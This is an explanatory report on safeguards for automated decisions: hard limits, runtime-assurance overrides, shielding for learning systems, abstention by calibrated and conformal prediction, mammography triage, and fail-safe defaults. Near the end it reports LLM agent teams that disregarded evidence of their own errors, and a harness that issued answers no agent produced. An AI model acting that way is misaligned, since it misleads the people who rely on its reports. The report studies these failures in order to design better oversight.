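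A workaround that falsifies data can do more damage than the error the limit was meant to prevent, because other programs will treat the false value as real data. Designers can check the data for such workarounds. If a limit blocks demands above $5,000 and the number of demands for $4,990 suddenly rises, staff are probably splitting or altering larger ones. A second limit on the total each claimant owes would catch the split demands.

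Hospitals where staff accepted hard stops had generally involved the staff in designing them, revised the alerts several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to how rarely the alerts appeared. These are the hospitals' own explanations, and nobody tested them separately.

### Limits that go out of date

Citigroup's trading system had a control that suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and they did not review it again until after the accident on 2 May 2022. That day the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. According to the FCA, a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the losses. The firm returned the threshold to 5% four days after the accident.

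People can also change limits without authority. In a separate Citigroup system for quoting prices, traders made about 985 changes to a maximum size between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The PRA found that 31 of these changes were increases and that the traders did not know they needed approval. A limit that its users can change is effectively a soft warning, so changing it should require a credential that the traders do not have.

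A limit can also stop working without anyone changing it. When Citigroup's engineers switched off a check that another system already performed in January 2021, a software bug also switched off a control on duplicate orders. Four months later, the system generated more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that should have raised it was off.

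Warnings also accumulate. CLN's *Focus on Laboratory Stewardship* describes a laboratory that built more than 100 alerts over the years and now has to review the oldest ones. An outdated alert interrupts people for no benefit and may lead them to dismiss useful alerts too.

Every limit should have a named owner and a review date. FINRA advises brokers to test whether blocks trigger and to check that temporarily changed limits return to their old values, and the same advice applies here. Counting how often a limit triggers can't replace testing it, because a count of zero could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that the limit is off.

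### When to use a hard limit

A hard limit is the right choice when the forbidden region is clear, legitimate exceptions are rare, and a false block does little harm.

| Action | Is the forbidden region clear? | Are exceptions rare? | Harm from a false block | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a basket of shares above $4 billion | Yes | Probably, on most desks | A delayed trade | Hard limit |
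| Repeating a laboratory test within a day | Yes | Apparently | A telephone call | Hard limit with an override code |
| Ordering a daily blood count | No, it depends on the patient | No | A missed change in the patient's condition | Soft warning |
| Combining warfarin with the antibiotic | Yes | No, some patients need both | Delayed treatment | Hard limit only with a fast route for urgent cases |
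| Infusing ten times the usual dose | For most drugs | For most drugs | Possibly serious in an emergency | Hard limit, set separately for each ward |

A designer can often satisfy these conditions by narrowing the limit. "No large trades" is too vague to enforce, but "no basket above $4 billion" is clear and has few exceptions. A soft warning can then cover less extreme values, if it appears rarely and the designer doesn't assume it catches more errors than measurements show.

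A hard limit also needs a safe way to stop the action. Blocking a trade or a repayment demand leaves things as they were, but a car heading off the road needs a mechanism that steers or brakes.

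## Building automatic overrides that act in time

An automatic override is for errors that cause damage faster than a person can respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that worked. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unable to respond. The aircraft's override then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

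Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. A main controller, which can be a person, an ordinary program or an AI model, does the job. A monitor predicts whether the main controller's next command would cause the system to cross a boundary. If it would, a simple backup controller takes over. In the version called the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches completely from one controller to the other.

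The designer has to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, which is much easier than proving that a complex main controller works. In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that with 95% confidence by testing alone, and they would have to start again after each change to the software. With a proven override, they can change the main controller without repeating the proof.

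### The switching rule

The monitor must act before the system reaches the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit anything, but no braking can save it. A state is safe only if the backup can still keep the system within its limits from there. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the switching rule as follows:

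Command sent = main controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the backup's command

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stationary truck. Its brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it by 8 metres per second every second.

Stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 6 + 25 = 31 metres

Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

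1. It measures the car's speed and the gap to the truck.
2. It predicts both for a tenth of a second later, assuming the main controller's command goes through. At a steady 20 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 2 metres.
3. It calculates the stopping distance at the predicted speed.
4. If the predicted gap is at least that long, it passes the command on. Otherwise, it brakes fully.

When the gap is 34 metres, the predicted gap is 32, so the monitor lets the car continue. At the next check, the gap is 32 metres and the predicted gap is 30, so the monitor brakes and the car stops with a metre to spare. If the monitor had waited for one more check, the car would have hit the truck. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have to notice the truck from at least 55 metres away.

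This rule gives a guarantee because every command the monitor passes leaves the car somewhere it can still stop. The backup is therefore still available at the next check, whatever the main controller does.

The guarantee depends on the numbers being right. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car only half as fast, a car that starts braking 32 metres away will hit the truck at about 14 metres per second (31 mph). The designer could assume the road is always wet, but then the monitor would brake at almost 58 metres and interrupt a driver on a dry road who was about to brake at 50 metres and stop comfortably. It is better to measure how slippery the road is, if the sensors can do so reliably.

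The monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check whether it would succeed, so it doesn't need a list of every safe state. Some designs also adjust the main controller's command just enough to make it safe, so the car might brake gently at first.

Manheim describes a similar rule for self-driving cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Each car stays far enough behind the one in front to stop even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car obeys the rules, the cars provably never collide. However, Manheim notes that such proofs require full knowledge of how the system behaves.

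The proof also covers only the boundary the designer chose. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work on these overrides concerns immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. A vehicle could avoid both and still use so much fuel on a detour that it can't finish its journey.

### Shielding a system that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. The program may try dangerous actions while it learns, and may keep taking them if they earn a reward. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed placing a separate program, called a shield, between the learner and its surroundings in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes a safety rule, such as "never open the valve while the pump is running", in temporal logic, a formal language for describing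 sequences of events. An algorithm then builds the shield from the rule.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or check each choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. It can work during training as well as in use.

A shield usually needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each result, and designers seldom have this information. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) instead use a range of possible probabilities, given by the designer, and require the learner to obey the rule often enough even in the worst case within that range. They prove that their shield allows all the strategies that meet this standard and no others.

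Too little data can still make that range so wide that the shield blocks useful actions. Suppose a warehouse robot may use a ramp only if it slips less than 2% of the time. If it slipped once in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%, so the shield must keep it off the ramp. If it slipped 100 times in 10,000 trials, the rate is probably no higher than 1.2%, and the shield can allow the ramp. Because these ranges come from samples, the true rate still has a small chance of lying outside them. The proof would also no longer apply if the ramp's surface changed, for example because somebody waxed it.

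### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The override that saved the student pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system first prompts the pilot to act when impact is imminent. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, steers away from the ground and then hands control back. It always uses the same manoeuvre, rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up.

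In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would reduce the risk by a factor of 50. The number of rescues is not enough to confirm the 98% figure, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

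The flight tests are better evidence that the manoeuvre works. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If future dives resembled those in the tests, the failure rate would probably be below one in 550. The tests ended in 2010, and by 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system.

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, so an override that acted early would interfere constantly. Auto GCAS limits unnecessary activations mainly by acting late, because a pilot who is awake and intends to pull up will normally have done so before impact is imminent. The warning gives the pilot another chance to act first, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system. An unconscious pilot is protected without doing anything. The 1,670 successful recoveries show that the system acts when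 it should, but they don't measure how often it would act unnecessarily in normal flying.

An override that acts late leaves little room for error. If the terrain map is wrong by more than the system's safety margin, the aircraft may pull up too late.

### Automatic emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking has much more evidence behind it because millions of cars have it. The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between car manufacturers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

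The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they compared two kinds of crash. Automatic braking should reduce how often a car runs into the one ahead, but not how often another car hits it from behind. They used the second kind of crash to estimate how much each group of cars was exposed to traffic. Suppose that for every 100 times another car hits them from behind, cars without automatic braking hit the car ahead 100 times and cars with it do so 50 times. The estimated reduction would then be 50%. They also adjusted for factors such as weather and the driver's age.

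| Rear-end crashes | Reduction, all model years | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| With fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

In the study's summary, the improvement for all crashes is 44% to 53%, slightly higher than in the detailed results. The improvement is statistically clear for all crashes, but not for those with fatal or serious injuries, which are much rarer.

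A 49.1% reduction is a risk reduction factor of about 2. Some of the reduction may come from drivers reacting to a warning, because every car in the study with automatic braking also had a collision warning. The data also did not show whether the braking was switched on at the time of a crash, so the study may understate the effect of the braking.

PARTS found little benefit from warnings alone in crashes where a single car leaves the road. Cars that only warned the driver about drifting out of the lane had 2% fewer of these crashes, which could easily be chance. Cars that could also steer back had 5.3% fewer, but the difference between the two is small enough to be uncertain. Drivers also often switch lane-keeping systems off.

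For pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, the reduction was only 8.5%. Automatic braking was also less effective at preventing rear-end crashes in bad weather, for older drivers and in full-size pickup trucks. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems were not designed to handle.

Another study found a bigger benefit. General Motors vehicles with automatic braking had 57% fewer injury crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). General Motors produced the study with the University of Michigan, and it covers only the company's own vehicles.

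### Speed, darkness and false braking

Braking distance increases with the square of speed. In the earlier example, doubling the speed to 40 metres per second (about 90 mph) raises the stopping distance from 31 to 112 metres, so the sensors must recognise an obstacle more than three times as far away. In 2022, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four cars, which avoided 17 of 20 rear-end crashes at 30 mph but only about 30% at 40 mph (Streetsblog, *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Fail at Deadliest Crash Speeds*, 2022).

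Cars have improved since then. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later rated 22 of 30 vehicles good or acceptable in a test at higher speeds, according to Automotive Fleet. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA's new standard requires cars to intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers two more years, until September 2031, to meet the standard. The agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Safety campaigners call the delay unnecessary.

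Crossing traffic is harder still because the monitor has to predict where another driver will turn. CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Intersection AEB Handles Left Turns* (2026) describes AAA tests in which four 2026 models avoided every crash in a standard left-turn test. Three of the four failed to prevent a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. One model did not respond during left turns without a turn signal. A driver who turns carelessly may also forget to signal, so a safeguard that needs the signal can fail when the driver makes a mistake.

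A monitor must also avoid braking needlessly. Suppose a driver spends 300 hours a year on the road and faces an imminent collision once in ten years. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes about 108 million checks over those ten years. If one check in a million wrongly triggered the brakes, the car would brake needlessly about 108 times for every real emergency. The monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for five checks in a row to agree, but at 45 mph the car travels another 8 metres during the extra 0.4 seconds.

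False braking has been a particular complaint about heavy trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truckers have described braking triggered by an overpass's shadow or by guardrails on a curve. NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The automatic braking then endangers anyone driving behind. Stopping is also harder with some loads, such as liquid in a tanker, which moves when the truck brakes.

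### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration explains the design and its correction in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020).

Boeing built MCAS, a software function on the 737 MAX, to correct how the control column felt, not to prevent crashes. The plane's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on the previous model, which made the column feel lighter than regulations allowed in some unusual manoeuvres. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Like an override, it acted by itself when a measurement rose above a threshold. That measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets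 the air.

MCAS took its angle-of-attack measurement from a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, that sensor was a replacement miscalibrated during an earlier repair. While the false reading continued, the pilots could correct the stabiliser with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several of these movements, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

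The original safety assessment accepted the hazard of an unwanted MCAS movement partly because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. Flight data from both accidents showed that the crews could not do this while also handling the other effects of the failed sensor. This was a common-cause failure, because the same fault set off MCAS and distracted the pilots who were supposed to stop it. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

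The redesign dealt with each part of the failure.

| Fault in the original | Change |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares two sensors and does not use them for MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly | It can activate once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilots' switch cannot reset it |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | A limit on the stabiliser's position leaves enough control for the pilots to fly with the column |
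| Some computer faults required quick action by pilots | A cross-check between the flight computers detects wrong commands and shuts them off |

Boeing also made the disagreement alert standard, and pilots received new procedures and training. But the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew responds after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system.

When two sensors disagree, the software has to stop using both because the comparison cannot identify the faulty one. That is acceptable for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. Comparing sensors would also miss a fault that shifted both readings by the same amount. Airlines therefore had to test each aircraft's two sensors against a known position before returning the aircraft to service.

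### Why decisions about people rarely meet the conditions

An override needs a boundary it can measure, a good enough prediction of what happens next, a backup that is safe wherever it might be triggered, and few false activations. An override that pulls an aircraft away from the ground comes close to meeting all of these conditions. The agency in the earlier examples, which demands that people repay benefits, would struggle to meet any of them.

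| Condition | Aircraft near the ground | Repayment decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable boundary | Height above the terrain | No instrument measures whether a debt is genuine |
| Good prediction | The laws of motion | The effect on a family depends on rent, illness and other facts the agency may not know |
| Safe backup | Level the wings and pull up | Pausing collection protects the claimant, but pausing a benefit payment could leave someone without food |
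| Few false activations | Pilots can see when the system acted unnecessarily | The agency may not learn for months whether a pause was justified |

The agency can still build an override for a narrower harm that it can measure. Suppose the law protects the first $450 of a claimant's weekly pay. Before each deduction, a separate program subtracts the planned amount from the claimant's latest pay and cancels the deduction if less than $450 would remain. The program would allow a $120 deduction from a claimant who earns $600, since $480 would remain. But if another creditor starts taking $50 the same week, the claimant will have only $430, and the program's prediction will be wrong, as the braking calculation was on a wet road. The program also won't stop a deduction from someone with a high income who owes nothing.

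Some decisions have no safe fallback. When a child-welfare agency decides whether to remove a child from home, either choice can do lasting harm, and so can waiting.

For systems that nobody can model well, Manheim suggests adjustable limits. Software would watch for unusual changes, and people would revise the limits as conditions changed, without having to check every decision. This would give people time to think, but it lacks the proof that makes a braking rule strong. In 2018, Manheim knew of no such system in use.

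## Letting the system decline cases it is likely to get wrong

A program can often estimate how likely its own answer is to be wrong, and abstain when that chance is too high, even on a question that no instrument can measure, such as whether a debt is genuine. Statisticians call this selective prediction.

To abstain, a program needs a confidence score, which ranks cases by how likely its answer is to be right, and a threshold, the lowest score at which it may decide alone. A higher threshold means fewer errors among decided cases but leaves more cases undecided.

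Suppose the agency's program would make 500 errors if it decided 10,000 cases. The agency sets the threshold so that the program decides only the 8,000 cases with the highest scores.

| Cases | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Decided | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Declined | 2,000 | 420 | 21% |

The declined fifth of the cases contains 84% of the errors. If the program had declined 2,000 cases at random, they would have contained only about 100 errors, and the error rate among the rest would still have been 5%. The benefit therefore depends entirely on how well the score ranks the cases by their likelihood of error.

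The result also depends on what the agency does with the 2,000 declined cases.

| Use of the declined cases | Wrong decisions that take effect | Risk reduction factor | Correct decisions delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer catches half the errors | 290 | 1.7 | Only by the time the review takes |
| No adverse decision without new evidence | 80 | 6.3 | 1,580 |

A catch rate of one half is close to the best that reviewers achieved in the 2026 tests described earlier. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 80 errors, because nobody reviews the cases the system decides. Defaulting to no adverse decision removes far more errors, but 1,580 people who do owe money will not receive a demand until the agency finds more evidence.

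### Calibration

An agency can choose its threshold by comparing costs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a wrong demand costs $1,500 and a declined case costs $40, and that someone eventually settles each declined case correctly. Declining is cheaper when the chance of error is above 40/1,500, or 2.7%, so the program should decide a case only if it is at least 97.3% likely to be right.

This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the program is right about 97% of the time when its score is 97%. To test this, the agency can take cases with known answers, group them by score and count how many the program got right in each group. If it was right in only 900 of 1,000 cases with a score of 97%, the real error rate is 10%, almost four times the break-even rate.

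An overconfident program may still give higher scores to the cases it is more likely to get right. The agency can then replace each score with the accuracy it measured at that score. But suppose a program scores every case at 95% and is right 95% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, yet the agency can't use its scores to choose which cases to decline, because no threshold separates the likely errors from the other answers.

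### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from cases with known answers and gives a mathematical guarantee about errors. The program keeps every answer it cannot rule out, and decides the case only if one answer remains. For a guarantee of 99%, the agency would proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 past cases with known answers that nobody used to build the program. These are the calibration cases.
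2. For each one, calculate a misfit score: 1 minus the probability the program gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the 990th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, keep every answer with a misfit of 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.
5. Decide the case if exactly one answer remains. Otherwise, decline it.

If the program gives "owes the money" a probability of 92% and "does not owe it" 8%, only the first answer remains and the program decides. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, both remain and the program declines.

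More generally, with *n* calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the misfit in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Here the position is 1,000 × 0.99, or 990.

The method guarantees that, in at least 99% of new cases, the correct answer will be among those kept. If a new case comes from the same population as the 999, its misfit is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. The guarantee holds even if the program is poor, but a poor program will more often keep both answers and decline the case.

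The 99% guarantee applies to all cases, including the declined ones. In 10,000 cases, the agency should expect the program to drop the correct answer in at most about 100. The program hasn't dropped the correct answer in any case where both answers remain, so all 100 errors could be among the cases it decides. If it decides 8,000 cases, up to 1.25% of its decisions could be wrong. If it decides only 2,000, up to 5% could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, and with an unlucky set the true miss rate could be nearer 1.5%.

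New cases must also resemble the calibration cases. If the benefit rules change in April, misfits from the previous year may be of little use in predicting errors in May. Calibrating only on cases that went to appeal would violate this assumption from the start, because people who appeal probably differ from those who don't. The agency can reduce the problem by recalibrating regularly on a fresh random sample and by holding unfamiliar types of case before they reach the program.

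### How an average can hide errors in one group

A program can meet its 99% guarantee and still be wrong far more often about one group than another. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 claimants have salaries and 1,000 do seasonal work. The program makes 20 wrong decisions about salaried claimants and 80 about seasonal workers. The overall error rate is 1%, as the agency intended, but it is 0.2% for salaried claimants and 8% for seasonal workers.

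The agency can fix this by calibrating each group separately, which requires enough cases from each. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 calibration cases per group. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the program has to keep every answer and decline every case. Even with enough data, the program may decline many more seasonal workers than salaried ones, and the seasonal workers will wait longer for a decision. Separate calibration also protects only the groups the agency has thought to list.

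### Sorting scans in breast-cancer screening

Researchers have tested this kind of sorting most thoroughly in breast-cancer screening. In Sweden, Germany and the UK, two people normally read every mammogram, although very few scans show cancer. Some AI software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and a screening programme can use the score to decide how many people should read that scan.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* calculated what would have happened if Norway's programme had left low-scoring scans unread. Radiologists had found cancer in 688 of the 99,489 women in the study. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many more scans each step leaves unread for every additional cancer it misses.

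| Scans left unread | Reading saved | Known cancers missed | Extra unread scans per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 3,700 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 2,500 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 for the densest of four grades of breast tissue | 72.1% | 23 (3.3%) | 630 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 for the two densest grades | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) | 490 |

Each step saves more reading but misses cancers at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports a similar pattern in another analysis, where leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of scans unread would have missed no known cancers, 70% would have missed 0.3%, and 80% would have missed 2.6%. Both analyses count only cancers radiologists had found at screening, so they do not show how the software would handle cancers radiologists overlooked.

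Letting software decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a radiologist can also be more accurate than using either alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on past scans in which this combination detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with 84.6% for the software alone and 87.2% for the average radiologist without AI. The combination also raised fewer false alarms than either.

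The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures for cancers found and workload.

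| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. They are a useful measure of missed cancers, although some may not have been visible at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. That range does rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's aim. *Augmentation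 or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI does not show that software can safely clear scans by itself, because at least one radiologist read each scan. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking suspicious areas.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The study tested a strategy in which scans that software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced the reading workload by 63.6%. Compared with standard reading, cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%,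 or about seven more women called back for each additional cancer found.

The study seems to have used a paired design, in which the same scans also went through standard reading. If so, radiologists could still catch a cancer that the software had cleared. Counting the cancers found at screening also leaves out any that both strategies missed. Finding those requires follow-up, which took two years in MASAI.

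Software has also screened people for eye disease without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which no specialist at the clinic reread the images that the program had assessed. The program detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

Large breast-screening programmes still use a human reader. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, two radiologists read each scan. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced a trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women and test whether one specialist can replace two for most scans. A specialist will still see every scan.

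### Whether a language model's confidence predicts its errors

A language model can state how confident it is in an answer, but this helps only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI agents. Each agent answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gave its confidence as a percentage.

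The researchers then calculated how many answers a person would have to review for the agent and reviewer together to be right at least 76% of the time. They chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range was at least 76%.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
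| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Accuracy on the half of cases with the highest confidence | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Share of cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the agent still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two agents differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But comparing agents at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, yet it needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. Qwen had few usable thresholds near the target, so it had more review and higher reliability than the test required.

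The review figures depend on an assumption about people. The calculation was:

Reliability = share decided × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

If Claude Sonnet 5 decides 70% of cases with 84% accuracy and reviewers get 90% of the other 30% right, overall accuracy is about 86% (0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.90). The 90% is an assumption, because no reviewer took part. Based on the published figures, roughly half of the answers Sonnet 5 sent for review were already right. To raise that to 90%, reviewers would have to correct about four in five of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. Reviewers in the tests described earlier did much worse.

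Across the 16 agents, an agent's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its confidence predicted its errors. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one ranged from 56% to 71%, while guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini models gave 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. One of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave only five confidence values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case for review.

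Even the best agents got about one in six answers wrong in the half they were more confident about. The repayment agency example uses an assumed error rate of 1% among decided cases, so stated confidence like this would be far too unreliable for choosing which cases to decide there.

The threshold also needs a margin for error, because one that just meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on the next. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of these thresholds met the target on the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without the margin.

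Agents that work through long tasks may also ignore signs that they have gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent that disregards such evidence seems unlikely to lower its stated confidence because of it. The sample contained only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice and correct their errors, and the language model may have made mistakes in its analysis.

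In 26 of 58 runs with one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. When an agent crashes like this, the software should treat the case as declined instead of issuing an answer.

### When declining helps

Abstention works when errors are concentrated in the low-confidence cases and there is something better to do with those cases than decide them.

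A system that reads orthopaedic notes came close to meeting the first condition. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), it was right in 71.5% of cases when it decided all of them. When it declined 27.7% of them, it was right in 84.4% of the rest. The published counts imply that about 62% of the answers it withheld were wrong. It still made roughly 560 errors in the 3,600 or so cases it decided, so it would need a higher threshold or other safeguards before anyone relied on it.

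A confidence score can fail to flag errors, as mammogram screening shows. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in Norwegian data, software gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These figures are for a newer version of the software, which raised the first from 87.1% but left the second almost unchanged. Giving extra attention to only the highest-scoring scans would therefore miss more than half of the interval cancers.

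The agency would have the same problem with a normal-looking wage record that belongs to another worker, because the program would probably be confident in its wrong answer. Staff can look for such errors by rechecking a random sample of the cases the program decided.

When a case is uncertain, the best response is often to collect new information. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a trial among women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI software rated as high-risk. The rate of what the researchers called "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among those who had an additional MRI scan. An MRI scan can show tumours that a mammogram does not, whereas another person looking at the same mammogram has no new information.

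A more thorough review can also help. In the UK study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each scan without seeing the AI's results. If they cleared a scan that the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious area marked.

When the system declines a repayment case, the agency could ask the employer for payslips covering the disputed weeks. If the payslips settle the question, the agency can send a correct demand or close the case. If the employer no longer has them, the case stays undecided, and the result depends on the agency's chosen default.

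## Choosing what happens when the system fails or cannot decide

Designers should choose in advance what happens when a system crashes, loses its data or declines to decide a case. This fail-safe default should be the least harmful outcome available. Without a default, there will still be an outcome, but nobody will have chosen it. For example, a benefits program that stops halfway through a claim leaves the claimant without money, just as a refusal would.

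The least harmful outcome depends on what the system controls. In a power cut, the electric lock on a fire exit should open, but the lock on a hospital's drug store should stay shut. Designers have three basic choices.

| Default | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse | A bank holds a payment it cannot verify | People go without something they are entitled to |
| Let through | An agency keeps paying a benefit while its records are unavailable | Errors and fraud get through too |
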